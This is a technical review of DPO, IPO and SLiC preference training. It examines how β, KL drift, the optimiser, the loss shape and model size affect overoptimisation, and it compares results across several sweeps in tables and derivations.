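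Distance from the reference model may not be a universal warning sign either. An earlier paper from the same group, *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), argues that moving away from the supervised model isn't inherently bad if the metrics improve. Its method deliberately lets the policy move further from the starting model by updating the reference model during training, either by blending in the policy's weights or by copying them at intervals. On this view, a decline at a certain d is specific to one training recipe, and a better recipe could go further before quality falls. The higher peaks of online training in the DeepMind experiments fit this view.

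### Sharp changes on small tests

Curves that don't measure answer quality can also bend sharply as β changes. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B with DPO at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1, and tested them on 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims. Each probe measures how much more probability the model gives to the correct answer than to an incorrect one.

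For Mistral, the average logic score was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 and negative at the other ten values. Accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, peaked at β = 0.02, but Mistral's formatting score was highest by a wide margin at the smallest β. Qwen changed smoothly across the sweep, and LLaMA's logic score stayed negative.

This is weak evidence for or against the hump. The logic score averages just three probes, and its highest value in the sweep was 0.16. Across five seeds at β = 0.006, Mistral's score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so much of the zigzag could be chance. Each run also used only 800 pairs (200 updates of four), less than 1% of the number in the Pythia sweep. Pollanen varied β without plotting KL, and the order of points along a β axis needn't match their order along a KL axis. In one DPO sweep, Kruzhilov found that the final KL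 was highest at an intermediate β.

### A sweep with no decline

The clearest counterexample is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), one of whom led the 2024 sweep. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories at β = 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes treated as the better one.

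Each checkpoint's Elo rating came from the gold model's verdicts. A gap of 400 Elo points normally means odds of ten to one. The peak rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the smallest value tested. That difference would normally mean a win rate of about 99%. The peak at β = 0.02 was slightly higher than at 0.01, but there was no sign of a fall at the smallest values of β.

The algorithm was online DPO, which uses the same loss as ordinary DPO but draws its pairs from the current policy. At every update, the policy generated two new answers to each prompt, and a smaller judge, trained to imitate the gold model, chose between them. This removes much of the problem that Rafailov and colleagues had blamed for the decline, because if an answer that has never been compared becomes likely, the policy will soon generate it and the judge will label it.

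The runs lasted about 260 updates and may also have stopped too early, or too close to the starting point, to show a decline. The smoothed KL values recorded at the peaks were 0.061 for the largest β and 0.887 for the smallest. If those are nats per answer, both peaks lie below d = 1, well short of the d of 5.5 in the Llama experiments. Raychev and colleagues therefore favour smaller β within the tested range and make no claim about where the optimum lies.

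Online DPO can still overoptimize. In another experiment from the same paper, at β = 0.02, a policy trained with a judge that reasons before giving its verdict reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The β sweep is therefore an exception to the idea that less regularisation soon hurts, but only for one kind of judge, one task and a short run. It doesn't change the evidence about training on fixed pairs.

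### Is a gold model better than a GPT-4 judge?

A gold model takes little compute to run, which let the DeepMind group use 2,048 prompts per checkpoint. Anyone with the weights can also reproduce its scores years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw a commercial model.

The more important advantage is that the gold model both labeled the training data and scored the policies. In the Pythia sweep, a policy could lose points by learning human preferences that differ from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. With a gold model, a drop in win rate means the policy got worse by the same standard used to label its training data.

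Quality can also decline without contradictory labels. Tang and colleagues ran each pair through their preference model in both orders and labelled it by the sign of the difference, so the same pair always got the same label. This rules out the disagreement in Rafailov and colleagues' three-answer example, yet the curves still fell.

A gold model only approximates human judgment. The gold model in the Llama experiments had a validation accuracy of 75.2%, and the one for story writing agreed with 79% of the vote-based labels. Both figures come from answers like those in the training data. A policy at large d produces answers unlike them, so a gold model is least reliable on the falling side of the curve. It may score good but unfamiliar answers too low, or bad ones too high.

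The choice of judge seems to matter a good deal. Nguyen and colleagues used both a trained reward model and GPT-4o mini to score five methods on Anthropic's conversations. DPO won 82% of comparisons under the reward model and 71% under GPT-4o mini. Both judges ranked the same method first but ordered the rest differently, and a length-penalised version of DPO came second under one and last under the other.

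The story-writing experiments had a similar problem. In two settings, Raychev and colleagues compared policies trained with judges that answer directly to policies trained with judges that reason first. The direct-answer policies' gold ratings were 135 and 269 points higher, which implies win rates of about 69% and 82% on the usual Elo scale. A different, larger Qwen3 judge preferred them in 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) in the first setting and 25 of 40 (63%) in the second. The samples are small and the judges followed different instructions, but the lead measured by the gold model mostly disappeared. In one of these settings, 94% of the highly rated stories began with the same line.

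Quality declined both when GPT-4 models judged policies trained on human labels and when gold models judged policies trained on those gold models' labels. A quirk of GPT-4 Turbo can't explain both declines. A bias common to language-model judges still could, and these studies can't rule it out because none of them had people rate answers along the curve.

| Study | Policy and data | Gold score | β | Result |
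|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | T5X 770M; four datasets | 11B gold preference model | 0.1–1 | Offline IPO rises, then falls on all four |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B; TL;DR and Anthropic data | 8B gold reward model | 0.01–0.1 | DPO falls after its peak at β = 0.01 |
| *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* | Pythia-1B; TL;DR | GPT-4o | 0.05, 0.005 | DPO drops from 55.8% to 14.7% after one epoch |
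| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3B and 8B, Mistral 7B; TL;DR and UltraFeedback | GPT-4o and benchmark win rates | 0.0007–0.1 | Best β inside the range for DPO and IPO; size of decline unclear |
| Pollanen | Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen1.5, all 7B | 14 capability probes | 0.0005–0.1 | Sharp changes in Mistral, smooth in Qwen; KL not plotted |
| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3; story writing, online DPO | 32B gold judge | 0.002–0.1 | Best at the smallest β; no decline in the range |

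## How do the loss function and the model size change the curve?

In Rafailov and colleagues' Pythia sweep, the 1B model drifted further than the larger models, scored lower and declined sooner with every loss. IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same β. Other experiments suggest that this is largely because a given β restrains IPO more strongly, and that the losses reach about the same peak quality once β is tuned for each.

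### How hard does each loss push?

Training moves the policy in proportion to the slope of the loss. For one preference pair, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∇g(βρ) = (slope of the loss in ρ) × (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l))

The reference model is fixed, so it drops out of the second factor, which is the same for DPO, IPO and SLiC. On a single pair, all three losses therefore move the policy along the same line. They differ only in how hard they push, and in whether they ever stop or reverse. The slopes are:

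| Loss | Slope with respect to ρ |
|---|---|
| DPO | −βσ(−βρ) |
| IPO | 2β(βρ − 1) |
| SLiC | −β while ρ < 1/β, then 0 |

A negative slope means a larger margin lowers the loss, so training raises the margin. In DPO's slope, σ(−βρ) is the probability, according to the implicit reward, that a person would prefer the rejected answer. The slope is therefore steepest for pairs the policy ranks wrongly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls βσ(−βρ) the "gradient coefficient".

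With β = 0.05, the IPO and SLiC targets lie at 20 nats, and the slopes are:

| ρ (nats) | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −0.037 | −0.200 | −0.050 |
| 0 (start of training) | −0.025 | −0.100 | −0.050 |
| 10 | −0.019 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 20 | −0.013 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.006 | +0.100 | 0 |
| 60 | −0.002 | +0.200 | 0 |

The weight DPO gives a pair is at most β. At a margin of 20 nats, DPO still increases the margin with 27% of that maximum weight, and at 60 nats with 5%. SLiC stops increasing the margin at 20 nats. IPO starts reducing it beyond that point, and at 60 nats its gradient is twice as strong as at the start of training, in the opposite direction.

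IPO's starting slope is four times DPO's, but this probably had little effect in the Pythia sweep. The sweep used RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, so a constant factor mostly cancels. The relative weights of different pairs matter more. IPO puts most of its weight on the pairs furthest from the target, while SLiC equally weights every pair that hasn't reached the margin.

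### What happens when raters nearly agree?

DPO's push never reaches zero, and Azar and colleagues built their case for IPO on the consequences. Suppose that a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and that the data contain many labels for this pair. Averaging the loss over both kinds of label gives the margin at which training would settle if the pair were on its own. That margin is log(p/(1 − p))/β for DPO, (2p − 1)/β for IPO, and 1/β for SLiC whenever p is above one half. With β = 0.05:

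| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| 80% | 28 | 12 | 20 |
| 99% | 92 | 20 | 20 |
| 100% | no limit | 20 | 20 |

A larger β shrinks DPO's margin, but it only divides the log-odds of the preference, which grow without bound as p approaches 1. This is why Azar and colleagues argue that DPO's KL regularisation gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic. They trace the problem to DPO in effect maximising these log-odds. Raising a preference from 98.2% to 99.3% adds about as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50% to 73%. IPO instead maximises the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1.

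Small samples make this worse. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. The preference then looks certain in the data even though people disagree. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward models underfit. Their reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy.

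In their main demonstration, Azar and colleagues used three answers and one label for each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. They trained a small policy for 18,000 steps and repeated each setting with ten seeds. The DPO policy put all its probability on A at every regularisation strength, but the IPO policy did not when regularisation was strong. The exact minimum of the IPO loss on these data gives A a probability of 45% at τ = 1, where regularisation is stronger, and 96% at τ = 0.1. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with more losses and found that the hinge loss behind SLiC also kept the policy closer to the reference model.

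DPO should do better on real datasets than in this case. Tang and colleagues point out that preferences between real answers are almost never deterministic. A language model also can't set the margin of each pair separately, so similar pairs with opposite labels limit each other's margins.

IPO's protection is also limited. Its squared loss regularises the policy towards the reference model only on the log-ratios of pairs in the data, although Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) state the claim without this limit in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a single best policy assumes that the data cover every answer the reference model could give. They show in their appendix that when an answer is missing, as in the three-answer example from the 2024 study, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss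 too, so IPO can limit KL only indirectly.

### Why do DPO and SLiC behave alike?

Azar and colleagues tested their argument only on toy problems with three or four answers. Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with Pythia language models gave it some support. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than the other losses at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization, with little or no decline in quality at 6.9B parameters.

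They also found that DPO and SLiC performed similarly, which is harder to explain. SLiC stops widening the log-ratio margin between preferred and rejected responses once it reaches 1/β, while DPO keeps widening it. For this reason, Tang and colleagues say that SLiC's hinge loss and IPO's squared loss regularise more strongly than DPO at a fixed β. If DPO declined mainly because it keeps widening the margin, SLiC should have held up better.

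One possible reason is that many pairs never reached the target margin of 1/β. Kruzhilov shows that under plain gradient descent the margin changes at a rate proportional to the learning rate times β, so a short run can end with the margin well below the target. SLiC and DPO are not very different below the target, because SLiC's weight is constant and DPO's falls by only a quarter between a margin of zero and the halfway point. IPO's weight falls by half over the same distance, so IPO would slow down even if few pairs reached the target.

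The hinge loss also pushes harder than DPO on pairs that raters disagree about. Its target is the same whether 60% of raters agree or all of them do, and it exceeds DPO's target whenever fewer than 73% agree. If much of the data is contested, this harder push may offset SLiC's early stop on the easy pairs.

Once a pair's margin passes 1/β, SLiC's loss on that pair stops increasing it, but updates from other pairs still can. Of the three losses, only IPO pushes a margin back down when it exceeds its target. IPO's loss depends only on the margin, though, so it would not stop both answers in a pair from losing probability together.

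Rafailov and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. The noise in each point could also have hidden a modest advantage for SLiC.

### Does IPO's advantage survive at equal KL?

A lower KL at the same β doesn't make IPO a better loss, because β doesn't have the same strength in each formula. Tang and colleagues show this with a Taylor expansion around ρ = 0. Near the start of training, any smooth loss g behaves like the IPO loss with a coefficient of

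β · g″(0) / |g′(0)|

For DPO, g″(0) = 1/4 and g′(0) = −1/2, so the regularisation coefficient is β/2. DPO at β = 0.1 therefore starts with about the same regularisation as IPO at β = 0.05. The hinge loss is linear near zero, so it has no such regularisation until a pair reaches the target.

IPO might therefore follow the same curve of quality against KL as DPO, but with a lower KL at each β. A sweep over a fixed set of β values could then end before IPO reached the KL at which quality falls, making IPO look immune to the decline. The 2024 paper's text doesn't give the KL range for each loss, so this remains a possible explanation of the flat result at 6.9B.

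Tang and colleagues compared six losses, including DPO, IPO and the hinge, on the summarisation data across a wide range of KL values. An 11-billion-parameter gold model served as both labeller and judge. For each loss, they trained policies at several values of β and two learning rates for 20,000 updates, and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 updates. The win rate rose and then fell for every loss, and the peaks had similar heights at similar KL values.

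The best β was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others, although another part of the paper puts DPO's best value near 1. At large β, the squared loss kept the policy closest to the reference model, followed by the hinge loss and then DPO. At small β, the three differed little. Their slopes suggest this is because all three losses push with nearly constant weight when the target is far out of reach.

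This is good evidence against a large advantage for IPO at equal KL, but a small one could have gone undetected. Each checkpoint's win rate came from 256 prompts, and the policies were much smaller than the 6.9B model on which IPO did best in the Pythia sweep. The appendix lists their size as 110 million parameters, but elsewhere lists 700 million for a model of the same class. A second experiment used the original human labels, with Google's PaLM 2 judging 2,000 summaries. Nearly all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, again with similar peaks, and they were roughly even in direct comparisons at β = 0.1.

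IPO may still be the safer choice for a developer who sets β without measuring KL. But its benefit is least certain at small β, where overoptimization is mainly a danger and where Tang and colleagues found the losses hardest to tell apart. Which values of β count as small depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so the Pythia runs could have stayed within the range where IPO's regularization still works.

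### Do tuned losses differ in quality?

The β sweeps by Gorbatovski and colleagues allow a fairer comparison of DPO and IPO, because each loss was tested at its own best β and learning rate. On TL;DR, DPO beat the reference summaries in 91.2% of comparisons and IPO in 91.4%, a difference of one summary out of 500. The supervised model that both started from won 35.6%.

On the harder UltraFeedback task, the 8B model scored 19.0% on ArenaHard with DPO and 19.1% with IPO. IPO led by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where each score had a standard error of about 0.8. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of all eight losses, at 24.5%. But on ArenaHard it scored 15.9%, compared with 22.3% for SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. Because the ranking changes with the benchmark, these results give little reason to prefer one loss in general.

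The best settings also show how misleading a comparison at equal β can be. Gorbatovski and colleagues use the IPO formula with the halved target, 1/(2β), so their IPO coefficients must be doubled to match the formula in the Pythia sweep:

| Model and data | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO (converted) | IPO target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 0.05 | 0.01 | 100 nats |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.002 | 500 nats |
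| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 0.002 | 500 nats |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 0.002 | 500 nats |

IPO's best β is smaller than DPO's in every row, by a factor of 1.5 to 5. The Taylor expansion implies that it should be smaller by a factor of two, and experiments by Tang and colleagues also found it to be smaller. Few pairs are likely to reach a target of 500 nats in one epoch. If so, IPO gave its best results on UltraFeedback at settings where the pull-back that distinguishes it from DPO was hardly active.

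Gorbatovski and colleagues did find that it mattered whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. Four of their eight losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise and push each answer's score up or down separately. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on all the metrics. For the 8B Llama model, a permutation test over the 70 ways of dividing eight losses into two groups of four gave p = 0.014, the smallest value possible. The results for the 3B model were mixed on UltraFeedback, and on TL;DR the best score (92.6%) came from a pointwise loss.

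Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses do worse because they use some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. DPO, IPO and SLiC are all pairwise, so this finding doesn't show which of them is better. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't include SLiC in their comparison, and evidence on a tuned SLiC still comes mainly from Tang and colleagues' hinge runs.

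These results are compatible with the claim that IPO declines less at a badly chosen β. Comparing losses at their tuned β values measures only their peak quality, and two losses with the same peak could still decline at different rates beyond it.

### What does a larger model change?

Model size had a more uniform effect than the loss function in the Pythia sweep. Under all three losses, the 1B model had lower win rates and much higher KL values than the larger models at the same settings, and it showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both did much better. Rafailov and colleagues describe the 6.9B model as less prone to overoptimization, most clearly with IPO.

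Part of the gap in win rates between model sizes comes from the starting models, not from drift. Each size was trained from its own supervised model, and all were compared with the same dataset summaries, so a weaker starting model gives a lower curve from the outset. The gain over the starting model would better measure what preference training added, but the starting win rates are not in the paper's text.

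KL values are also hard to compare between sizes, because each policy's KL is measured from its own reference model. Suppose a 1B policy and a 6.9B policy wrote the same summaries with the same probabilities. If the 6.9B reference model gave those summaries an average log-probability of −40 and the 1B reference model gave them −55, the smaller policy's KL would be 15 nats higher. If the larger policy's KL were 25 nats, the smaller policy's would be 40, which puts the larger at d = 5 and the smaller at d = 6.3. A higher KL for the 1B policy may therefore partly reflect how far its reference model was from writing good summaries.

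Having more room to improve can't explain why a small model declines early, since that alone should make it peak at a larger d. A small model may be less able to change its ranking of two answers without also changing the probabilities of many others. That would fit the results, but the sweep doesn't test it.

All the model sizes were trained with the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. In the tuned UltraFeedback runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO's best learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for both the 3B and the 8B Llama models, the highest value they tried. These runs show no sign that the best rate changes quickly with size in this range, but they are little evidence about a 1B model. DPO's best β was smaller at 8B than at 3B, as expected if larger models tolerate weaker regularisation, but IPO's was the same at both sizes.

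The evidence on size comes from only three models in one family, with a sevenfold range of parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger models to future work. Their results are strong evidence that a 1B model's behavior is a poor predictor of a 7B model's. It is unknown whether the decline keeps shrinking above 7B or only moves to a higher KL.

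## Is a smaller β the same thing as a larger KL budget?

In theory, a smaller β lets the policy drift further from the reference model, but it doesn't guarantee more drift in a run of fixed length. β also multiplies the gradient, so under plain gradient descent a very small β slows learning so much that the policy barely moves. In a sweep by Kruzhilov, the KL divergence that the policy reached rose and then fell as β shrank. Optimisers such as RMSProp and Adam cancel most of this slowdown at the values of β that developers use.

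### The two roles of β

In theory, β sets where training would end if it ran long enough. For a pair on which 80% of raters agree, cutting β from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the margin that minimises DPO's loss from 28 to 2,773 nats.

The speed of training depends on β too. Nguyen and colleagues expand the loss around ρ = 0, where every run starts. For DPO, taking one factor of β outside the bracket gives

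average loss ≈ log 2 + β · ( −½ · E[ρ] + (β/8) · E[ρ²] )

The first term in the bracket rewards larger margins and the second limits them. The β inside the bracket sets the balance between the two, which is its role in the theory. The β outside multiplies the whole gradient, as a learning rate would.

Kruzhilov interprets the inner role statistically. If λ is the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF and s measures how noisy the raters' choices are, then β = λ/s. Preference pairs determine only this ratio, so a sweep over β can't distinguish a weaker penalty from noisier raters.

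Even the inner β doesn't control KL directly. Nguyen and colleagues built a problem with four possible answers and compared the gradient of the squared term with the gradient of the KL divergence, for β between 0.05 and 1. The gradients pointed in similar directions when β was large, but at small β their agreement dropped quickly and could turn negative, in which case limiting the margins would have raised the KL. The squared term works like a KL penalty only if the pairs come from the current policy, and in offline training they don't.

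### Drift under plain gradient descent

Kruzhilov isolated the outer role by training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each update is the gradient times the learning rate. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with the standard DPO loss on 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset from Nvidia. The training used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights, in this case about 33 million parameters.

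The runs at all 14 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.3, used the same peak learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁴), batch size (24) and training length (six epochs, or 9,078 updates). Each value had one to five seeds. The KL estimates used eight sampled answers to each of 256 validation prompts.

At the start of training, the gradient's size divided by β varied by only about 2% over a twentyfold range of β, as the formula predicts. The table shows the results for ten of the settings at the epoch with the best validation score for ranking the pairs. The last column comes from a formula explained below.

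| β | KL per token (nats) | Mean margin (nats) | Margin ceiling from the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 63 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 171 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 269 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 385 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 429 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 380 |
| 0.0015 | 0.61 | 73 | 202 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |

As β decreases from 0.3 to 0.0025, KL rises a hundredfold, consistent with the usual reading. Below 0.0025, KL falls as β decreases. At β = 0.0005, the setting that should permit the most drift, KL is only 4% of its peak. The peak of 1 nat per token is a large drift, exceeding the 0.6 nats per token that d = 5 would mean for a 40-token summary.

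### Where does learning stop?

Kruzhilov explains the reversal with a model of a single preference pair. The slope of the DPO loss at a margin ρ has size βσ(−βρ), and the model assumes that learning stops once this falls below a tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for several things at once: noise in the gradient, the decaying learning rate and the end of the run. (It has nothing to do with the τ in the IPO loss.) Setting βσ(−βρ) equal to τ gives 1 + e^(βρ) = β/τ, and so

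ρ_max = ln(β/τ − 1) / β, for β > 2τ

The slope is steepest at the start of training, where it equals β/2. If β is below 2τ, the slope starts below the tolerance and the model predicts no learning. As β increases past 2τ, the ceiling rises steeply, peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines, because a larger β makes the gradient fade at a smaller margin.

With τ = 0.000637, the value Kruzhilov fitted to the measured margins, the ceiling is 429 nats at β = 0.0025, 138 at β = 0.027 and 50 at β = 0.1. It drops to zero as β decreases to about 0.0013.

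The measured mean margin at β = 0.0025 was 152 nats, about 35% of the ceiling. The gap is unsurprising, since the formula describes one idealised pair and the mean covers 1,920 validation pairs, half of which had margins below 87 nats. The ceiling is not a strict limit, though, as one validation pair in twenty had a margin above 708 nats at the same β. Pairs share the model's parameters, so training on some pairs can raise the margins of others well past the point where those pairs' own gradients would have faded.

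The formula also fits the shape only roughly. The ratio of measured mean to ceiling is 27% at β = 0.02 and 60% at β = 0.3. Kruzhilov estimated τ as 0.000599 from the position of the peak and 0.000637 from the shape of the curve. Both estimates use the same sweep, so their agreement doesn't test the model on new data.

The formula is least accurate at the smallest values of β, where it predicts no movement but the policies moved by 16 and 28 nats. Slow learning explains these numbers better than a threshold does. Under SGD, each update initially raises the mean margin by about η · g² · β/2, where η is the learning rate and g is the size of the gradient of the margin. Kruzhilov measured g at about 250 early in training, and the learning rates over the whole run add up to about 0.91. The total is then 14 nats at β = 0.0005 and 28 nats at β = 0.001. The match is partly luck, because the calculation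 assumes g stays at its starting size. Still, it suggests that these policies were learning throughout and that training ended before they could move further.

A finite run is enough to produce a peak, even without any tolerance. At tiny β the drift is proportional to β, and at large β the gradient fades early, so the drift must be largest somewhere in between. Under either explanation, a higher learning rate should move the peak to a smaller β, so whether 0.001 is a "small" β depends on the rest of the recipe. Kruzhilov also trained at a learning rate 2.5 times as high, but with only three widely spaced values of β, which are too few to locate the new peak.

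### What do RMSProp and Adam change?

Few developers train language models with plain SGD. Adam, the usual choice, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Write the gradient as β · h, where h is everything except the outer β. The update is then

−η · m / (√v + ε/β)

where m is the running average of h, v is the running average of h², and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The outer β has cancelled everywhere except beside ε, which is 10⁻⁸ by default. The same argument applies to RMSProp.

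The cancellation fails only when ε/β is comparable to √v. Kruzhilov estimated that Adam's step would shrink by half early in training at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2 on Anthropic's conversations. Both thresholds fell as the gradients grew. Training runs agreed with the estimate for Qwen3-4B. The policy stayed near the reference model when β was 10⁻⁶ or below, and it clearly learned when β was 0.001. These figures come from LoRA training and could differ when all the weights are trained, but the smallest β in the published quality sweeps is 0.0005, hundreds of times the Qwen threshold.

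With Adam or RMSProp, a smaller β should generally mean more drift, because each pair keeps nearly its full weight until its margin is larger. But once β is so small that βρ stays near zero for every pair throughout the run, all pairs have about the same weight, and reducing β further changes almost nothing. The learning rate and the number of updates then determine how far the policy drifts. The smallest β values in a sweep may therefore produce nearly identical runs.

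In the Pythia sweep, which used RMSProp, Rafailov and colleagues report that the final KL clearly depended on β for all three losses. "KL budget" is therefore reasonable shorthand for β in that experiment.

For IPO, the effect of β on training speed depends on which of two forms of the loss the code uses. At the start of training, the slope is −2β for (βρ − 1)² and −1/β for (ρ − 1/(2β))². At β = 0.01, these are −0.02 and −100. Under SGD, cutting β would therefore slow training with the first form and speed it up with the second. An adaptive optimiser largely removes this difference too.

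### Separating the two roles

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by β and subtract a constant so that it equals zero at ρ = 0:

(1/β) · log( (1 + e^(−βρ)) / 2 )

Neither step moves the minimum. The slope becomes −σ(−βρ), which is −½ at the start for every β. The learning rate now sets the speed of training, and β sets only the margin at which a pair's gradient fades. The corresponding ceiling is ln((1 − τ)/τ)/β, which rises steadily as β falls. In the limit β = 0, the loss is −ρ/2, which has a constant gradient. Kruzhilov tried this limit with AdamW and found it less stable than training with a positive β.

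Under SGD, the new loss is identical to standard DPO with the learning rate divided by β. It lets a developer change β without also changing the speed of learning. It doesn't produce better models, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it does. A test on UltraFeedback with four seeds supported this. At β = 0.01, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.6% for the standard loss and 49.4% for the rescaled loss. At β = 0.02, the rates were 62.4% and 63.4%. Under Adam, the rescaling makes little difference because the optimiser already does most of the rescaling itself.

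The two standard runs in that test also show that models with nearly equal losses can drift by very different amounts. One run used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 10⁻³, and the other used twice the β and half the learning rate. After six epochs their validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their KL values were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token. The DPO loss depends only on the product βρ, so a margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a margin of 50 at β = 0.02. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed tenfold in KL. The UltraFeedback run that drifted further also had a win rate 14 points lower. This is consistent with the falling side of a hump, but two settings aren't enough to establish one.

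### β curves and KL curves

A hump in quality plotted against β is a different finding from a hump plotted against measured KL. Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep has no judged quality, but its measured KL peaks at β = 0.0025 and falls on both sides. If quality depended only on KL and always improved with it, quality would peak at the same β, producing a hump without any overoptimization.

Suppose quality peaked at a KL of 0.6 nats per token and then declined. A plot of quality against KL would show a single hump, but a plot against β would show two peaks, near β = 0.009 and β = 0.0015, with a dip between them where the policy had drifted too far.

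A β curve shows which setting worked best within one training recipe. A KL curve shows whether policies further from the reference model were worse, whichever setting took them there. The main published results divide as follows:

| Study | Quality shown against | What varies between points |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Measured KL | β; also checkpoints within runs |
| Tang and colleagues, four datasets | Measured KL | β, learning rate, run length, checkpoint |
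| *Generalized Preference Optimization*, six losses | Measured KL | β, learning rate, checkpoint |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Measured KL; also training time | β and method |
| *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* | β and number of epochs | β, epochs |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | β (best value); KL only as Pareto fronts | β, learning rate |
| Pollanen | β | β |
| Raychev and colleagues | β, with KL recorded at each peak | β |

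The evidence that quality falls at high drift comes mostly from KL curves, so the double role of β doesn't undermine it. The weakness of these curves is that KL is an outcome of training and nobody sets it directly. When a plot pools several learning rates and run lengths, as Tang and colleagues' plots do, two policies at the same KL may have been trained quite differently.

Some of the β results also rule out slow learning as an explanation. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, DPO's collapse at β = 0.005 got worse with every added epoch. If the policy had barely moved, more training would have helped. The learning rates in Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweeps, around 10⁻⁶, are typical of Adam and hundreds of times lower than the SGD rates above, so a weak gradient probably doesn't explain the poorer results at their smallest β.

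β may still affect quality in ways that KL doesn't capture. Rafailov and colleagues suggest one in an appendix. They treat the model as assigning a value to every partial answer, based on the values of its possible continuations. With a large β this value is close to their average, and with a small β it is close to their maximum. For two equally likely continuations worth 1 and 0, the partial answer would be worth 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. If the 1 is a mistake about text that the data never covered, a small β carries more of that mistake into the partial answer's value. Testing this would require policies with equal KL and different β. Two of Kruzhilov's settings, β = 0.002 and β = 0.005, gave nearly the same KL (0.83 and 0.84 nats per token), but the sweep includes no judgements of their answers.

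## How early does quality peak, and do training metrics show it?

In the Pythia sweep, most runs with a small β reached their highest win rate about a quarter of the way through the first epoch, or after about 180 updates. The usual training metrics give little sign of this peak. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor implicit-reward accuracy was clearly related to win rate, and the probability of the preferred answers can fall both before and after the peak.

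### The first quarter of the epoch

Rafailov and colleagues measured win rate and KL at four evenly spaced checkpoints within each run, as well as at the end. Most of the wide-budget 6.9B runs were at their best by about 25% of the data. Their win rates then fell while KL kept rising. The 1B and 2.8B models also tended to get worse after the first quarter, and their KL rose almost without a break. (Two captions refer to a "lower KL constraint" and a "low KL budget" here. Both seem to mean a small β, because the main text attributes the early peak to wider budgets.)

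The text describes narrow-budget (large β) runs only by contrast with small-β runs. The decline in quality after the first quarter of training was clearest at small β, so at large β it was presumably milder or came later.

The best checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through the 719-update epoch, at about update 180. The learning rate warms up over the first 150 updates, so this is only about 30 updates after it reaches its full value. Because the rate rises linearly, the warm-up is equivalent to about 75 updates at the full rate. If the rate then stayed constant, the policy received the equivalent of 105 full-rate updates by the best checkpoint and 644 by the end of the epoch, so by this measure it peaked after about 16% of its training.

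The checkpoints are at least 140 updates apart, so they locate the peak only roughly. The true peak could lie anywhere between the checkpoints before and after the best one, so a peak measured at 25% of the epoch could fall almost anywhere in the first half.

Even if quality stayed flat, noise would make the first of five checkpoints score highest in one run out of five, and the best checkpoint would beat the last by 3.6 points on average. One run with an early peak is therefore weak evidence, but chance is a poor explanation for the same pattern in most wide-budget runs. Those runs aren't fully independent, though, because the smallest values of β may produce nearly the same policy under RMSProp.

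### Data seen or distance moved?

Repeated exposure to the same examples, the usual cause of overfitting, can't explain a decline within the first epoch, when the model sees each pair only once. But the 25% figure may depend on the step size as much as on the data.

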